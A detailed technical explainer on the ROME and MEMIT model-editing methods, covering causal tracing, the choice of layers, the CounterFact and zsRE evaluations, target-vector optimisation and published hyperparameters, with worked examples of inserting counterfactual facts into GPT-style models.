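# How ROME and MEMIT edit facts in language models: layers, optimisation steps and the KL term

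## What ROME and MEMIT change in a model, and how an edit is judged

Model editing changes a fact that a trained language model reproduces by altering some of the model's weights directly, without training it again. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once. Overlapping groups of researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion developed the two methods.

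A model's training text stops at some date and contains mistakes. The project page for *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives two examples from GPT-3, which named Mike Pence as the current US vice president after he had left office and placed the star Arneb in the constellation Aquila instead of Lepus. Retraining a large model to fix such errors can be prohibitively expensive. Fine-tuning on the corrected sentence costs less, but the model may learn the correction only for that wording, or unintentionally change what it says about other subjects.

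ROME's main purpose was scientific. It was meant to help find where a model stores a fact. If rewriting one small part of the model changed the fact across many wordings, that part was probably where the fact was stored. ROME was not intended as a practical tool for large-scale updating, which MEMIT was designed to do.

Both papers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object o with a new object o*. Triples have a direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" count as separate facts, and changing both takes two edits. MEMIT also requires that none of its long lists of edits assign two different objects to the same subject and relation.

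### The parts of a transformer that matter here

GPT-style models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) has 48 layers, and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) has 28. Most of the original experiments used these two models, which are now old and small by current standards.

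Every layer adds two vectors to the running vector at each token:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). The running vector h is called the residual stream. Attention carries information between tokens, but at any token it can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The MLP works on one token at a time. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the prompt's final token into probabilities for the next token.

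When GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in", it makes its prediction at "in", two tokens after the tower's name ends. Anything the model retrieves at the name has to reach "in" through attention. ROME and MEMIT both read and write at the last token of the name, called the last subject token, which can be part of a word. In the slides for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", so the last subject token is "le".

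Inside the MLP are two matrices with a non-linear function σ between them:

m = W_out σ(W_in x)

The vector x is a normalised copy of the residual stream. GPT-2's MLP takes its input after the same layer's attention has added to the stream, while GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel. W_in expands the vector and W_out shrinks it back. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions and the expanded vector has 6,400 (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*). W_out, written W_proj in the ROME paper, is the MLP output matrix and the only kind of weight that ROME or MEMIT changes. One such matrix in GPT-2 XL holds about 10 million parameters, less than one per cent of the model's total.

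Why this matrix? Both papers treat it as a linear associative memory, an idea that goes back to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. A matrix turns any vector that enters it into another vector. If the vectors that enter are keys and the vectors that come out are values, then a matrix W that satisfies

WK ≈ V

stores the pairs, where K holds the keys as columns and V holds the matching values. Applied to an MLP, the key is the 6,400-dimensional vector that reaches the MLP output matrix at the last subject token, and it identifies the subject. The value is what the MLP then adds to the residual stream, which on this view encodes properties of the subject. Earlier work by Geva and colleagues had also described MLPs as key-value memories, but assigned the memories to individual neurons. Here a memory is a direction in the whole matrix.

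The linear picture also shows why editing is risky. A space of 6,400 dimensions has room for at most 6,400 keys at right angles to one another, and the model handles far more inputs than that, so keys overlap. Changing the output for one key tends to shift the output for every key that resembles it. The Space Needle's key presumably resembles those of other towers and other Seattle landmarks.

### One edit, from Seattle to Paris

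Suppose someone wants the model to complete "The Space Needle is in" with Paris. The work has four stages.

The researcher first chooses which layers to edit, once per model, not once per fact. The choice is based on causal tracing, an experiment that scrambles the subject's name and then restores internal states to see which of them bring back the right answer. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 for ROME on GPT-2 XL and layers 3 to 8 for MEMIT on GPT-J.

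The editing program next computes the key. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", most of them with some random words in front, and records the vector that enters the MLP output matrix at the last subject token. The key is the average of these vectors. Because the texts stop at the name, the key identifies the tower but contains no information about the relation being edited, so an edit to the tower's architect would start from the same key.

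The new location therefore has to come from the other half of the pair, the target vector. To find this vector, the program freezes every weight, substitutes a trial vector at the last subject token, and measures how probable "Paris" becomes as the next token. It then adjusts the trial vector by gradient descent and repeats the process, with each round counting as one optimisation step. In ROME, the trial vector replaces the output of the MLP at layer 18. In MEMIT, it replaces the whole residual-stream state at the highest critical layer, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. After the last step, the model predicts "Paris", but only while the program keeps substituting the vector.

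Changing the weights makes the substitution permanent. A closed-form formula gives a change to the MLP output matrix that makes the key produce the target vector, so this step needs no further training. ROME's change is "rank-one", meaning it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. In GPT-2 XL, the 8,000 numbers in those vectors determine the change to all 10 million entries of the matrix. The whole ROME edit took about two seconds on that model with a single graphics card.

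The KL term and the covariance term limit an edit's side effects at different stages. The KL term applies during the search for the target vector, before any weights change. In ROME's objective, it penalises changes to the model's next-token predictions for the essence prompt about the edited subject, here "Space Needle is a", so that the edit moves the tower to Paris without turning it into a restaurant or a university. The covariance term applies when the weights are changed. It uses statistics of ordinary keys, collected from Wikipedia text, to find the weight change that disturbs the matrix's other outputs least, without taking the model's predictions into account. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because the ROME paper uses λ for the coefficient of the KL term and the MEMIT paper uses it for that of the covariance term. This report uses λ_KL and λ_C instead.

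### An exact constraint against a compromise

The methods differ most in what they demand of the new weights. Gupta and colleagues put the two demands into the same notation. Let W₀ be the old matrix, Ŵ the new one, and K₀ a collection of keys whose outputs should stay as they are. For a key k* and target vector v*, ROME solves

minimise ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The new fact has to go in exactly, and the old outputs move as little as that allows. For a whole batch of edits with keys K_E and target values V_E, MEMIT solves

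minimise λ_C‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖ŴK_E − V_E‖²

This least-squares compromise minimises the sum of the errors on the new facts and the old outputs, with λ_C setting how much the old outputs count. It doesn't have to fit any single fact exactly. This helps when a batch contains subjects with similar keys, because producing very different outputs from nearly identical inputs takes large changes to the matrix.

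MEMIT also divides the change needed to reach the target vector among several layers. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is a separable procedure, and they are right about the algebra, since one can spread ROME's update over several layers or confine MEMIT's to one. A large batch doesn't strictly require least squares either. Their method EMMET, a batch version of ROME, keeps the equality constraint and handles up to 10,000 facts in one update. The usual summary is that ROME edits one layer and one fact exactly, while MEMIT edits several layers and many facts approximately. This describes the methods as published, but the number of layers, the number of facts and the exactness of the constraint need not be tied together in this way.

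### The zsRE and CounterFact tests

An edited model that outputs "Paris" after one particular prompt might have changed very little or far too much, so the tests also use reworded prompts and prompts about other subjects.

zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset. Both papers used 10,000 of its records, each with a question, a rephrasing and one unrelated question. One record asks in what year the Panzer 58 entered service (1958), and its unrelated question asks when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The facts are true, so this is a test of inserting correct information. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the right answer becomes the model's top prediction. The paraphrase score applies the same standard to the rephrasing, and specificity applies it to the unrelated question.

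The zsRE specificity score is poor at detecting an edit's side effects because it tests the model on unrelated facts. Editing a fact about a tank is unlikely to disturb an answer about an Australian labour strike, even if it disturbs answers about other tanks. Meng and colleagues noticed this when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on single facts. The zsRE specificity score fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent, while on a test with related subjects the same kind of fine-tuning cut the score from 78.1 to 40.4.

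The other test, CounterFact, comes from the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects, and its edits are deliberately false. True corrections can be too easy because the model may already rate the right answer as fairly likely, whereas it normally rates a false object as much less likely than the true one before the edit. The record below changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow.

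| Part of the record | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Requested edit | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow more probable than Ankara |
| Paraphrase prompts (two) | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow more probable than Ankara |
| Neighbourhood prompts (ten) | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara more probable than Glasgow |
| Generation prompts | "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" | Fluent text that fits the new location |

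The efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are the percentages of successes on the first three rows. Each score compares the probabilities of only two objects. An edit can therefore pass even if the model's top prediction is still some third word, which makes CounterFact's efficacy score more lenient than zsRE's. The scores also don't measure how far apart the two probabilities are, so the ROME paper reports the average gap between them as well.

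Some of the prompts are odd. In another record, which changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender, the edit prompt is just "Percy Snow, the", and both paraphrases open with an unrelated sentence. These sentences at least make the test harder to pass by memorising the wording of the edit prompt.

The neighbours are subjects that share the old object, in this case other organisations with headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose them because their keys should lie close to the edited subject's key, where leakage is most likely. The score does not compare the model before and after the edit. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores only 78.1 per cent, so a perfect editor would be expected to score about 78, not 100. The neighbourhood prompts also don't test other facts about Gazi University itself, such as its age or what it teaches.

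To combine the efficacy (ES), paraphrase (PS) and neighbourhood (NS) scores, both papers take the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

A single bad result lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, Meng and colleagues used CounterFact to train a version of MEND, a rival method in which an auxiliary network predicts the weight changes. It scored 100.0 on efficacy and 97.0 on paraphrases, but 5.5 on neighbours. The ordinary average of these scores is 67.5, but their harmonic mean is 14.9, which is lower than the unedited model's 30.5.

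Two further measures assess free text. Consistency compares the words of the generated passage with those of Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is true, so text about Gazi University should start to resemble text about institutions in Glasgow. Fluency is a weighted average of the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences, and it falls when the model repeats itself. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 626.6 on the scale the papers use. Fluency detects when a model keeps repeating one word, but it misses subtler damage. ROME and a constrained form of fine-tuning scored almost the same, at 621.9 and 621.4, but fifteen volunteers who compared their texts found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

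## How the layers to edit are chosen

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME and MEMIT with causal tracing, which measures which internal states the model relies on when it recalls a fact, without editing the model. They planned to edit the layers that produce those states. Both methods work at the chosen layers, but later experiments suggest that tracing wasn't a good basis for choosing which layers to edit for any individual fact.

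### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the program stores the residual-stream state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt names, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
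3. In the restoration run, the noise stays in place, but at one token and one layer the program overwrites the noisy state with the stored clean one. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored state carried information that the model uses to answer. Repeating that run for every token and layer gives a map of where such states are. Two differences in probability summarise the result for a fact with object o:

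total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

The total effect is the drop in the probability of the correct answer when noise is added to the subject, and the indirect effect is the rise in that probability when one hidden state from the clean run is restored. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), adding noise to "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

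Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They corrupted each prompt with noise whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's token embeddings, and averaged the results over ten random draws. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and about 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run. The average difference between the two, called the total effect, was 18.6 percentage points.

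Restoring a single state recovered much of this loss in two places. One was the top layers at the prompt's final token, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is read from there. The other was a band of layers at the last subject token, where restoring the state at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half the total effect. (The paper's appendix instead gives a probability of 15.0 per cent after this restoration, a gain of only 6.5 points.) The best layer varies from fact to fact, and choosing the most effective state at the last subject token for each fact raised the average probability to 19.5 per cent, a gain of 11 points.

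A residual-stream state contains everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far, so these results don't show which of the two matters. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. The 6.6 points come from restoring ten MLPs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8.7 points from restoring one whole state.

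A further test separates states that already contain the fact from states that mainly identify the subject. It restores a clean state at the last subject token but freezes the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so the MLPs above can't respond to the restored state. If the state loses its effect, it needed those MLPs to retrieve the fact; otherwise, it already contained the fact. In GPT-2 XL, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

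Meng and colleagues inferred from this that the lower layers first identify the subject, the MLPs in the middle layers then add its properties to the residual stream, and attention in later layers carries the relevant property to the final token.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from 2022, although attention in the first few layers mattered more in these models than in GPT-2 XL. The pattern has exceptions even within one model. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". ROME and MEMIT still edit at the last subject token in such cases.

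### ROME's single layer

Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. They described it as the centre of the MLPs' causal effect and as roughly the point where, in the freezing test, states stop depending on further MLP computation.

Layer 18 in the paper is probably layer 17 in software that counts from 0. The appendix counts layers from 0 in its results by layer and centres the MLP effect on layer 17, while Hase and colleagues, who count from 1, also give ROME's default in this model as 18. The same shift appears with GPT-J, where ROME's released settings specify layer 5, which Hase and colleagues call layer 6. Layer numbers for GPT-J and the later models below count from 0.

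Tracing only suggested a location, so Meng and colleagues checked it by editing. They ran ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL, taking the key from each token position in turn. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation to new wordings and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both. The researchers took this agreement between tracing and editing as evidence that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

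Two other results in the same paper fit that conclusion less well. The first is that restoring ten attention layers centred on layer 32 at the prompt's final token raised the correct answer's probability to 16.5 per cent, a gain of about 8 points and more than the MLPs gave at the last subject token. Yet when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33 to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave the new location on the original prompt but still described the tower as a symbol of France when asked what it was. ROME's edit carried over to such prompts. The editing experiment therefore ruled attention out, and showed that a large tracing effect was not enough to identify a good place to edit.

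The other result comes from the fine-tuning baselines, which changed the same kind of matrix as ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did best at layer 1 in GPT-2 XL, and for GPT-J the researchers chose layer 21. When they limited how far each weight could move, they chose layer 0 in both models. The facts were presumably in the same place whichever method was used, so if their location determined where to edit, the best layer shouldn't have varied this much.

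### MEMIT's range of layers

MEMIT uses the freezing test to select a range of layers. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each layer's state at the last subject token on 501 true statements that GPT-J predicts correctly. They repeated the measurement with the MLPs frozen at that token, and again with attention frozen.

Freezing attention did not change the curve, even though tracing in GPT-J had shown a strong effect for attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token. The researchers concluded that this attention was assembling the subject's name, not recalling facts about it. Freezing the MLPs opened a large gap between the two curves, which shrank after layer 8. They chose to edit layers 3 to 8, where the gap was largest. For GPT-NeoX, they used layers 6 to 10.

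The paper sets no threshold for how large the gap must be, so choosing where the range starts and ends takes some judgement. Restoring the state after layer 5 can only affect the MLPs above layer 5, so the gap there reflects the combined contribution of those later MLPs, not that of the layer 5 MLP, whose weights MEMIT will change. The gap shows that recall is still in progress after layer 5.

Still, edits in this range worked considerably better than edits to late MLPs with little causal effect. This supports generally preferring earlier layers to very late ones, but it can't show that tracing finds the best range, or that a given fact is easiest to edit where tracing locates it.

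### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues tested the second of these claims by comparing the tracing effect with the success of edits for each fact separately. Meng and colleagues had compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits there.

They started from a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, taking the strongest effect at any token. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

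rewrite score = (P_after(o*) − P_before(o*)) / (1 − P_before(o*))

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how well edits at that layer worked. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 5, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. Many facts also had their peak effect outside the range that MEMIT edits, for instance in layers 0 to 2 or 15 to 19, and ROME could still change them.

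Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

Most of the variation behind the 94.7 per cent figure probably comes from the last layer, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested. An edit at the last layer is bound to work poorly, because no attention remains above it to carry the change from the subject's name to the final token. The rewrite score is therefore little help in choosing among the other layers.

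For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For neighbouring subjects, the two factors together explained only 1.5 per cent. Tracing therefore contributes little to predicting either generalisation or the neighbourhood score.

One objection is that tracing finds where the model retrieves a true fact ("Spain"), which isn't necessarily where to insert a false one ("Sweden"). Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, some of them much closer to what tracing measures. The closest is fact forcing, which keeps the noise on the subject and trains the model to give the true answer anyway. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last two columns show how many percentage points of variation tracing explains beyond the choice of layer.

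| Task | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer, ROME | Added by tracing, ROME | Added by tracing, fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 94.7% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives under noise | 29.4% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 85.7% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0% | 0.0 | 1.1 |
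| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Knowing where a fact is stored didn't help with erasing it. This is the most informative result in the table, because erasure is where that knowledge should help if it helps with anything. Fact forcing showed only a weak relationship between tracing and editing, mainly for fine-tuning. With ROME, tracing added almost nothing even there. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement in fact forcing to the noisy input. They rule out the choice of target because error injection, tracing reversal and amplification have different targets but gave similar results. They also rule out the difference between raising and lowering a probability, because amplification and erasure gave similar results.

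They also considered whether facts are spread over so many layers that every edit changes part of the fact. To check, they selected 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME on the usual task. The overall result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for tracing effects measured only at the last subject token, and for a different way of locating facts that sets states to zero instead of restoring them. The experiments cover only two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters, and only short English prompts about simple relations.

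### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that the residual stream explains the result. Every layer adds to the stream, so a large enough addition at one layer may override those of five or ten others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and only some of them happen to. Hase and colleagues did not test this idea, and they noted a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on what earlier ones supply, so where information enters the stream should matter.

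The ROME paper similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a single fact would reveal little about which middle layer to edit, and we would expect the near-zero correlations there. The conjecture doesn't explain why ROME also succeeds outside the middle layers, but that success is clearest on the edit prompt itself, and in the paper's sweep of GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best in the middle layers.

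Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau, two members of the original teams, later returned to the question in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), which studied a 2.8-billion-parameter model that has neither attention nor MLPs. The three researchers cited Hase and colleagues as a reason to test edits directly instead of relying on tracing. For the corrupted run, they replaced the subject with another one, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, because adding noise can put a model into states that never occur with real text.

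Tracing again found an early site at the last subject token. ROME then scored well across a range of early to middle layers in each of the three matrices they tried, and they saw this as matching Hase and colleagues' results for transformers. But for two of the matrices, overall scores and generalisation fell after about layer 43. In the tracing results, states at the last subject token lost their influence after layer 46. Averaged tracing therefore roughly marked where edits stop working well here, although it didn't identify a best layer. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues, whose main result is about individual facts.

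Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer a different diagnosis in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*. They argue that tracing can only show how the model recalls the original object, because the new object is so improbable that interventions produce little measurable change in its probability. They say an editor should instead look for the stages at which the model treats the two objects differently.

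To find the layers, Shi and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts through the 2023 model LLaMA-7B. They applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states, as if each were the final one, and recorded how highly the old and new objects ranked. In the low layers, the old object rose in the ranking at the last subject token, while the new one barely moved. In the middle layers, both rose at the prompt's final token, which suggests that attention collects any candidate that fits the relation. In the higher layers, at the same token, the old object became more probable and the new one less so.

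Their method, JEEP, therefore edits MLPs in both low and high layers, but not in the middle ones. They report that it did best in all their tests on GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, with 1 to 10,000 edits. The argument about the old and new objects identifies a real gap in the reasoning behind ROME and MEMIT. But the measurement detects an object only once the information is in a form that the output layer can read, and a low layer may well encode the Space Needle's city in some other form.

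### Searching the layers directly

Researchers can also try every layer instead of inferring a good one. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli did this for Llama-3-8B in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024), citing the findings of Hase and colleagues as their reason. They made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits at each of the model's 32 layers, starting from the unedited model every time, and compared the overall CounterFact scores. They ran the search with ROME and with MEMIT confined to one layer.

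Editing layer 1, the second from the bottom, gave the best results. At that layer, ROME scored 100.0 on efficacy, 98.1 on paraphrases and 85.7 on neighbours, for an overall score of 94.2, and MEMIT scored 94.1 overall. Layer 1 was also best in the same search on Llama-2-7B, although Yao and colleagues had suggested layer 5 for that model in 2023.

| Model | Method | Layers edited | Basis for the choice | Source |
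|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 18 (probably 17 counting from 0) | Tracing, then a sweep | Meng and colleagues |
| GPT-J | ROME | 5 | Averaged tracing | Meng and colleagues |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 3 to 8 | Gap with MLPs frozen | Meng and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 6 to 10 | Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT on one layer | 1 | Search over layers | Yoon and colleagues |
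| Llama-3-8B | ROME, and MEMIT on one layer | 1 | Search over layers | Yoon and colleagues |

The rows don't support a fixed rule for depth, so a layer chosen for one model is at best a starting point for the next. Editing about a third of the way up would fit GPT-2 XL but be far too high in Llama-3. Yoon and colleagues didn't trace Llama-3, so their result doesn't show whether tracing would also have pointed to layer 1. It also doesn't show which range suits MEMIT when it edits several layers.

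The result of a direct search also depends on which scores it maximises. CounterFact's scores don't cover the edited subject's other properties, and Hase and colleagues found that including them changes the ranking of layers. They had GPT-J complete the prompt "{subject} is a" before each edit, then measured how much less probable those completions became afterwards. Later layers generally did better on this measure, which was mostly the opposite of the trend in the other scores. When the researchers averaged all four scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best layers were closer to the middle of the model. Layer 1 of Llama-3 scored best on a test that doesn't measure this kind of damage, and a search that did might well choose a later layer.

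## Finding the key and the target vector, and how many optimisation steps it takes

Once the layers are chosen, the editing program needs a key and a target vector for each fact. It reads the key directly from the model but has to search for the target vector, and this search takes most of the editing time. The search settings also affect how much probability the edited model assigns to the new answer.

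### Computing the key

The vector that enters the MLP output matrix at the last subject token depends partly on the words before the name. "Space Needle" at the start of a text produces a slightly different vector from "Space Needle" after a sentence about football. A key from only one of these contexts would fit the others less well, so Meng and colleagues average over several:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

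Here s is the subject's name, xⱼ is a short prefix that the model generates at random, and k(·) is the vector that enters the matrix at the last subject token. MEMIT computes the same average at every critical layer, so each fact has six keys in GPT-J.

The main text of the ROME paper describes 50 prefixes, each 2 to 10 tokens long, but the appendix describes 20, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10. The published results were probably produced with 20, because the MEMIT paper gives the same figure when it lists the default settings of ROME's code.

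Meng and colleagues also tried other sets of prefixes and compared the overall CounterFact scores.

| Prefixes | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1 |
| Ten of 5 tokens, ten of 10 | 89.2 |
| Ten of 5 tokens, ten of 10, ten of 50 | 89.3 |
| Thirty of 5 tokens, thirty of 10 | 89.2 |

Prefixes raise the score by about three points, and twenty short ones are enough. The search for the target vector uses prefixes too, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a better key.

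ROME's code departs from the formula in two ways. First, it puts each prefix in front of the whole edit prompt, not just the subject's name. Shi and colleagues do the same in JEEP. This makes little difference for "The Space Needle is in", where almost nothing comes before the name. But in "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", attention can carry information from "The headquarters of" to the last subject token, so the key can contain some information about the relation, which the formula rules out.

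The second difference is that the code uses the averaged key to set the direction of the weight change, but uses the key from the edit prompt with no prefix to set its size. The edited matrix therefore produces the target vector exactly for the unprefixed key, and only approximately for the averaged key.

### Searching for the target vector

ROME searches for an MLP output v that makes the new object probable after the edit prompt p, whatever prefix comes first. It minimises

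(1/N) Σⱼ −log P(o* | xⱼ + p, with m = v)

together with the KL term. In MEMIT, the search finds an addition δ to the residual stream at the highest critical layer, L. The corresponding part of the objective is

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P(o* | xⱼ + p, with h(L) + δ in place of h(L))

and the target vector is z = h(L) + δ.

If "Paris" has a probability of 1 per cent, its negative log-probability is 4.6. At 50 per cent it is 0.69, at 95 per cent it is 0.05, and it reaches zero only at 100 per cent. "Paris" is certain to be the top prediction once its probability passes 50 per cent, but the loss keeps falling as the probability rises. Without a stopping rule or a competing penalty, the optimisation would keep pushing the probability towards 100 per cent.

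Each optimisation step runs the model on all the prefixed prompts and calculates how the loss would change with each number in the trial vector. This gradient passes back from the loss to the subject's name through the attention layers above the edited layer. Adam, a standard gradient-descent algorithm, then adjusts the vector using this gradient.

If the new object has several tokens, the code adds all but the last of them to the prompt and averages the loss over the tokens.

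At the same layer and with the same settings, ROME's and MEMIT's searches would be identical, although their formulas differ. Like MEMIT's code, ROME's starts from δ = 0 and adds the same δ to the MLP output after every prefix, instead of substituting one fixed vector each time. At the end, it adds δ to the MLP output for the unprefixed prompt to get v*. Each layer's MLP output is added directly to the residual stream, so adding δ to that output changes the stream after the layer by exactly δ.

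In practice, they run at different layers: on GPT-J, ROME searches at layer 5 and MEMIT at layer 8.

Later methods have reused the same search. JEEP optimises two additions at once, one at the last subject token in a low layer and the other at the prompt's final token in a high layer.

### The published settings

The table combines settings from the ROME and MEMIT papers. The second column gives the defaults in ROME's code, most of which the MEMIT paper lists.

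| Setting | ROME, original paper | ROME on GPT-J, code defaults | MEMIT on GPT-J | MEMIT on GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the search takes place | MLP output, layer 18 of GPT-2 XL | MLP output, layer 5 | Residual stream, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum steps | 20 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Loss at which the search stops | 0.05 | 0.05 | Not given | Not given |
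| Weight decay | 0.0015 | 0.5 | Not given | Not given |
| Largest length of δ | Not given | Not given | 3/4 of the hidden state's length | 3/10 of the hidden state's length |

The search for the target vector uses a learning rate of 0.5, a thousand times higher than the 0.0005 Meng and colleagues used when they fine-tuned the model's weights for comparison. But the search adjusts only a few thousand numbers and keeps only the final vector.

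The two figures for weight decay differ by a factor of more than 300, but they may not be comparable. Weight decay normally shrinks a model's weights during training. In ROME's code, it is a penalty on the length of δ:

penalty = c ‖δ‖ / ‖v₀‖²

where c is the weight decay setting and v₀ is the original MLP output. A disabled line next to it in the code uses c‖δ‖² instead. If the value of 0.0015 belonged to that older formula, the larger number needn't mean a stronger penalty.

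The code also appears to make one fewer update than the number of steps. In each step, it computes the loss, checks whether to stop, and then updates the vector, but on the last permitted step it leaves the loop before the update. Twenty steps therefore give 19 updates, and the last step only measures the loss of the finished vector. This hardly matters with 20 steps, but it would with very few, because one step would leave δ at zero and change nothing.

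### Steps, learning rate and norm limit

How far the search can go depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the norm limit, which is the maximum length of δ.

Adam scales its updates so that the first one moves every number in the vector by about the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the length of δ after one update is about

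0.5 × √4096 = 32

MEMIT limits δ to three-quarters of the hidden state's length and scales it back whenever an update takes it past that limit. If the hidden state is shorter than about 43, this happens on the first update. Once δ is at the limit, further steps can still change its direction but can't make it longer.

In one MEMIT run on a 32-layer model, δ seems to have reached its maximum length at the first update. The run changed a person's native language to German, and the weight decay penalty rose from zero to 0.033 after that update and then stayed there. But the average probability of "German" rose from 0.2 to 8.0 per cent over the first three updates, so the later ones were still improving the direction of δ.

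With a much lower learning rate, the same number of steps might end before δ came near the limit. Doubling the steps would then lengthen δ, whereas at the published rate it might only refine its direction. Step counts such as "20 steps" are therefore not directly comparable between implementations that use different learning rates or limits.

The norm limit also restricts how far the direction of the residual stream can change. If the length of δ is at most a fraction r of the length of h, the angle between h and h + δ is at most arcsin(r), which is about 49 degrees for GPT-J and 17 degrees for GPT-NeoX. Direction matters more than length for the layers above because they normalise the vector before using it. The limit for GPT-NeoX is much stricter, so the search may be unable to make a new object very probable, however many steps it takes. Meng and colleagues don't explain why they chose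 such different limits.

ROME's code also has a norm limit, although the original paper doesn't mention one. The limit is relative to the length of the MLP output rather than the whole residual stream, so the same fraction would allow a different change in ROME than in MEMIT.

### What a loss of 0.05 requires

ROME stops early if the total loss falls to 0.05. The total includes the KL term and the weight decay penalty, neither of which can be negative. The average negative log-probability of the new object must therefore be 0.05 or less, which gives

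average probability ≥ e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951

or about 95 per cent. If the other two terms add anything to the loss, the probability has to be higher still.

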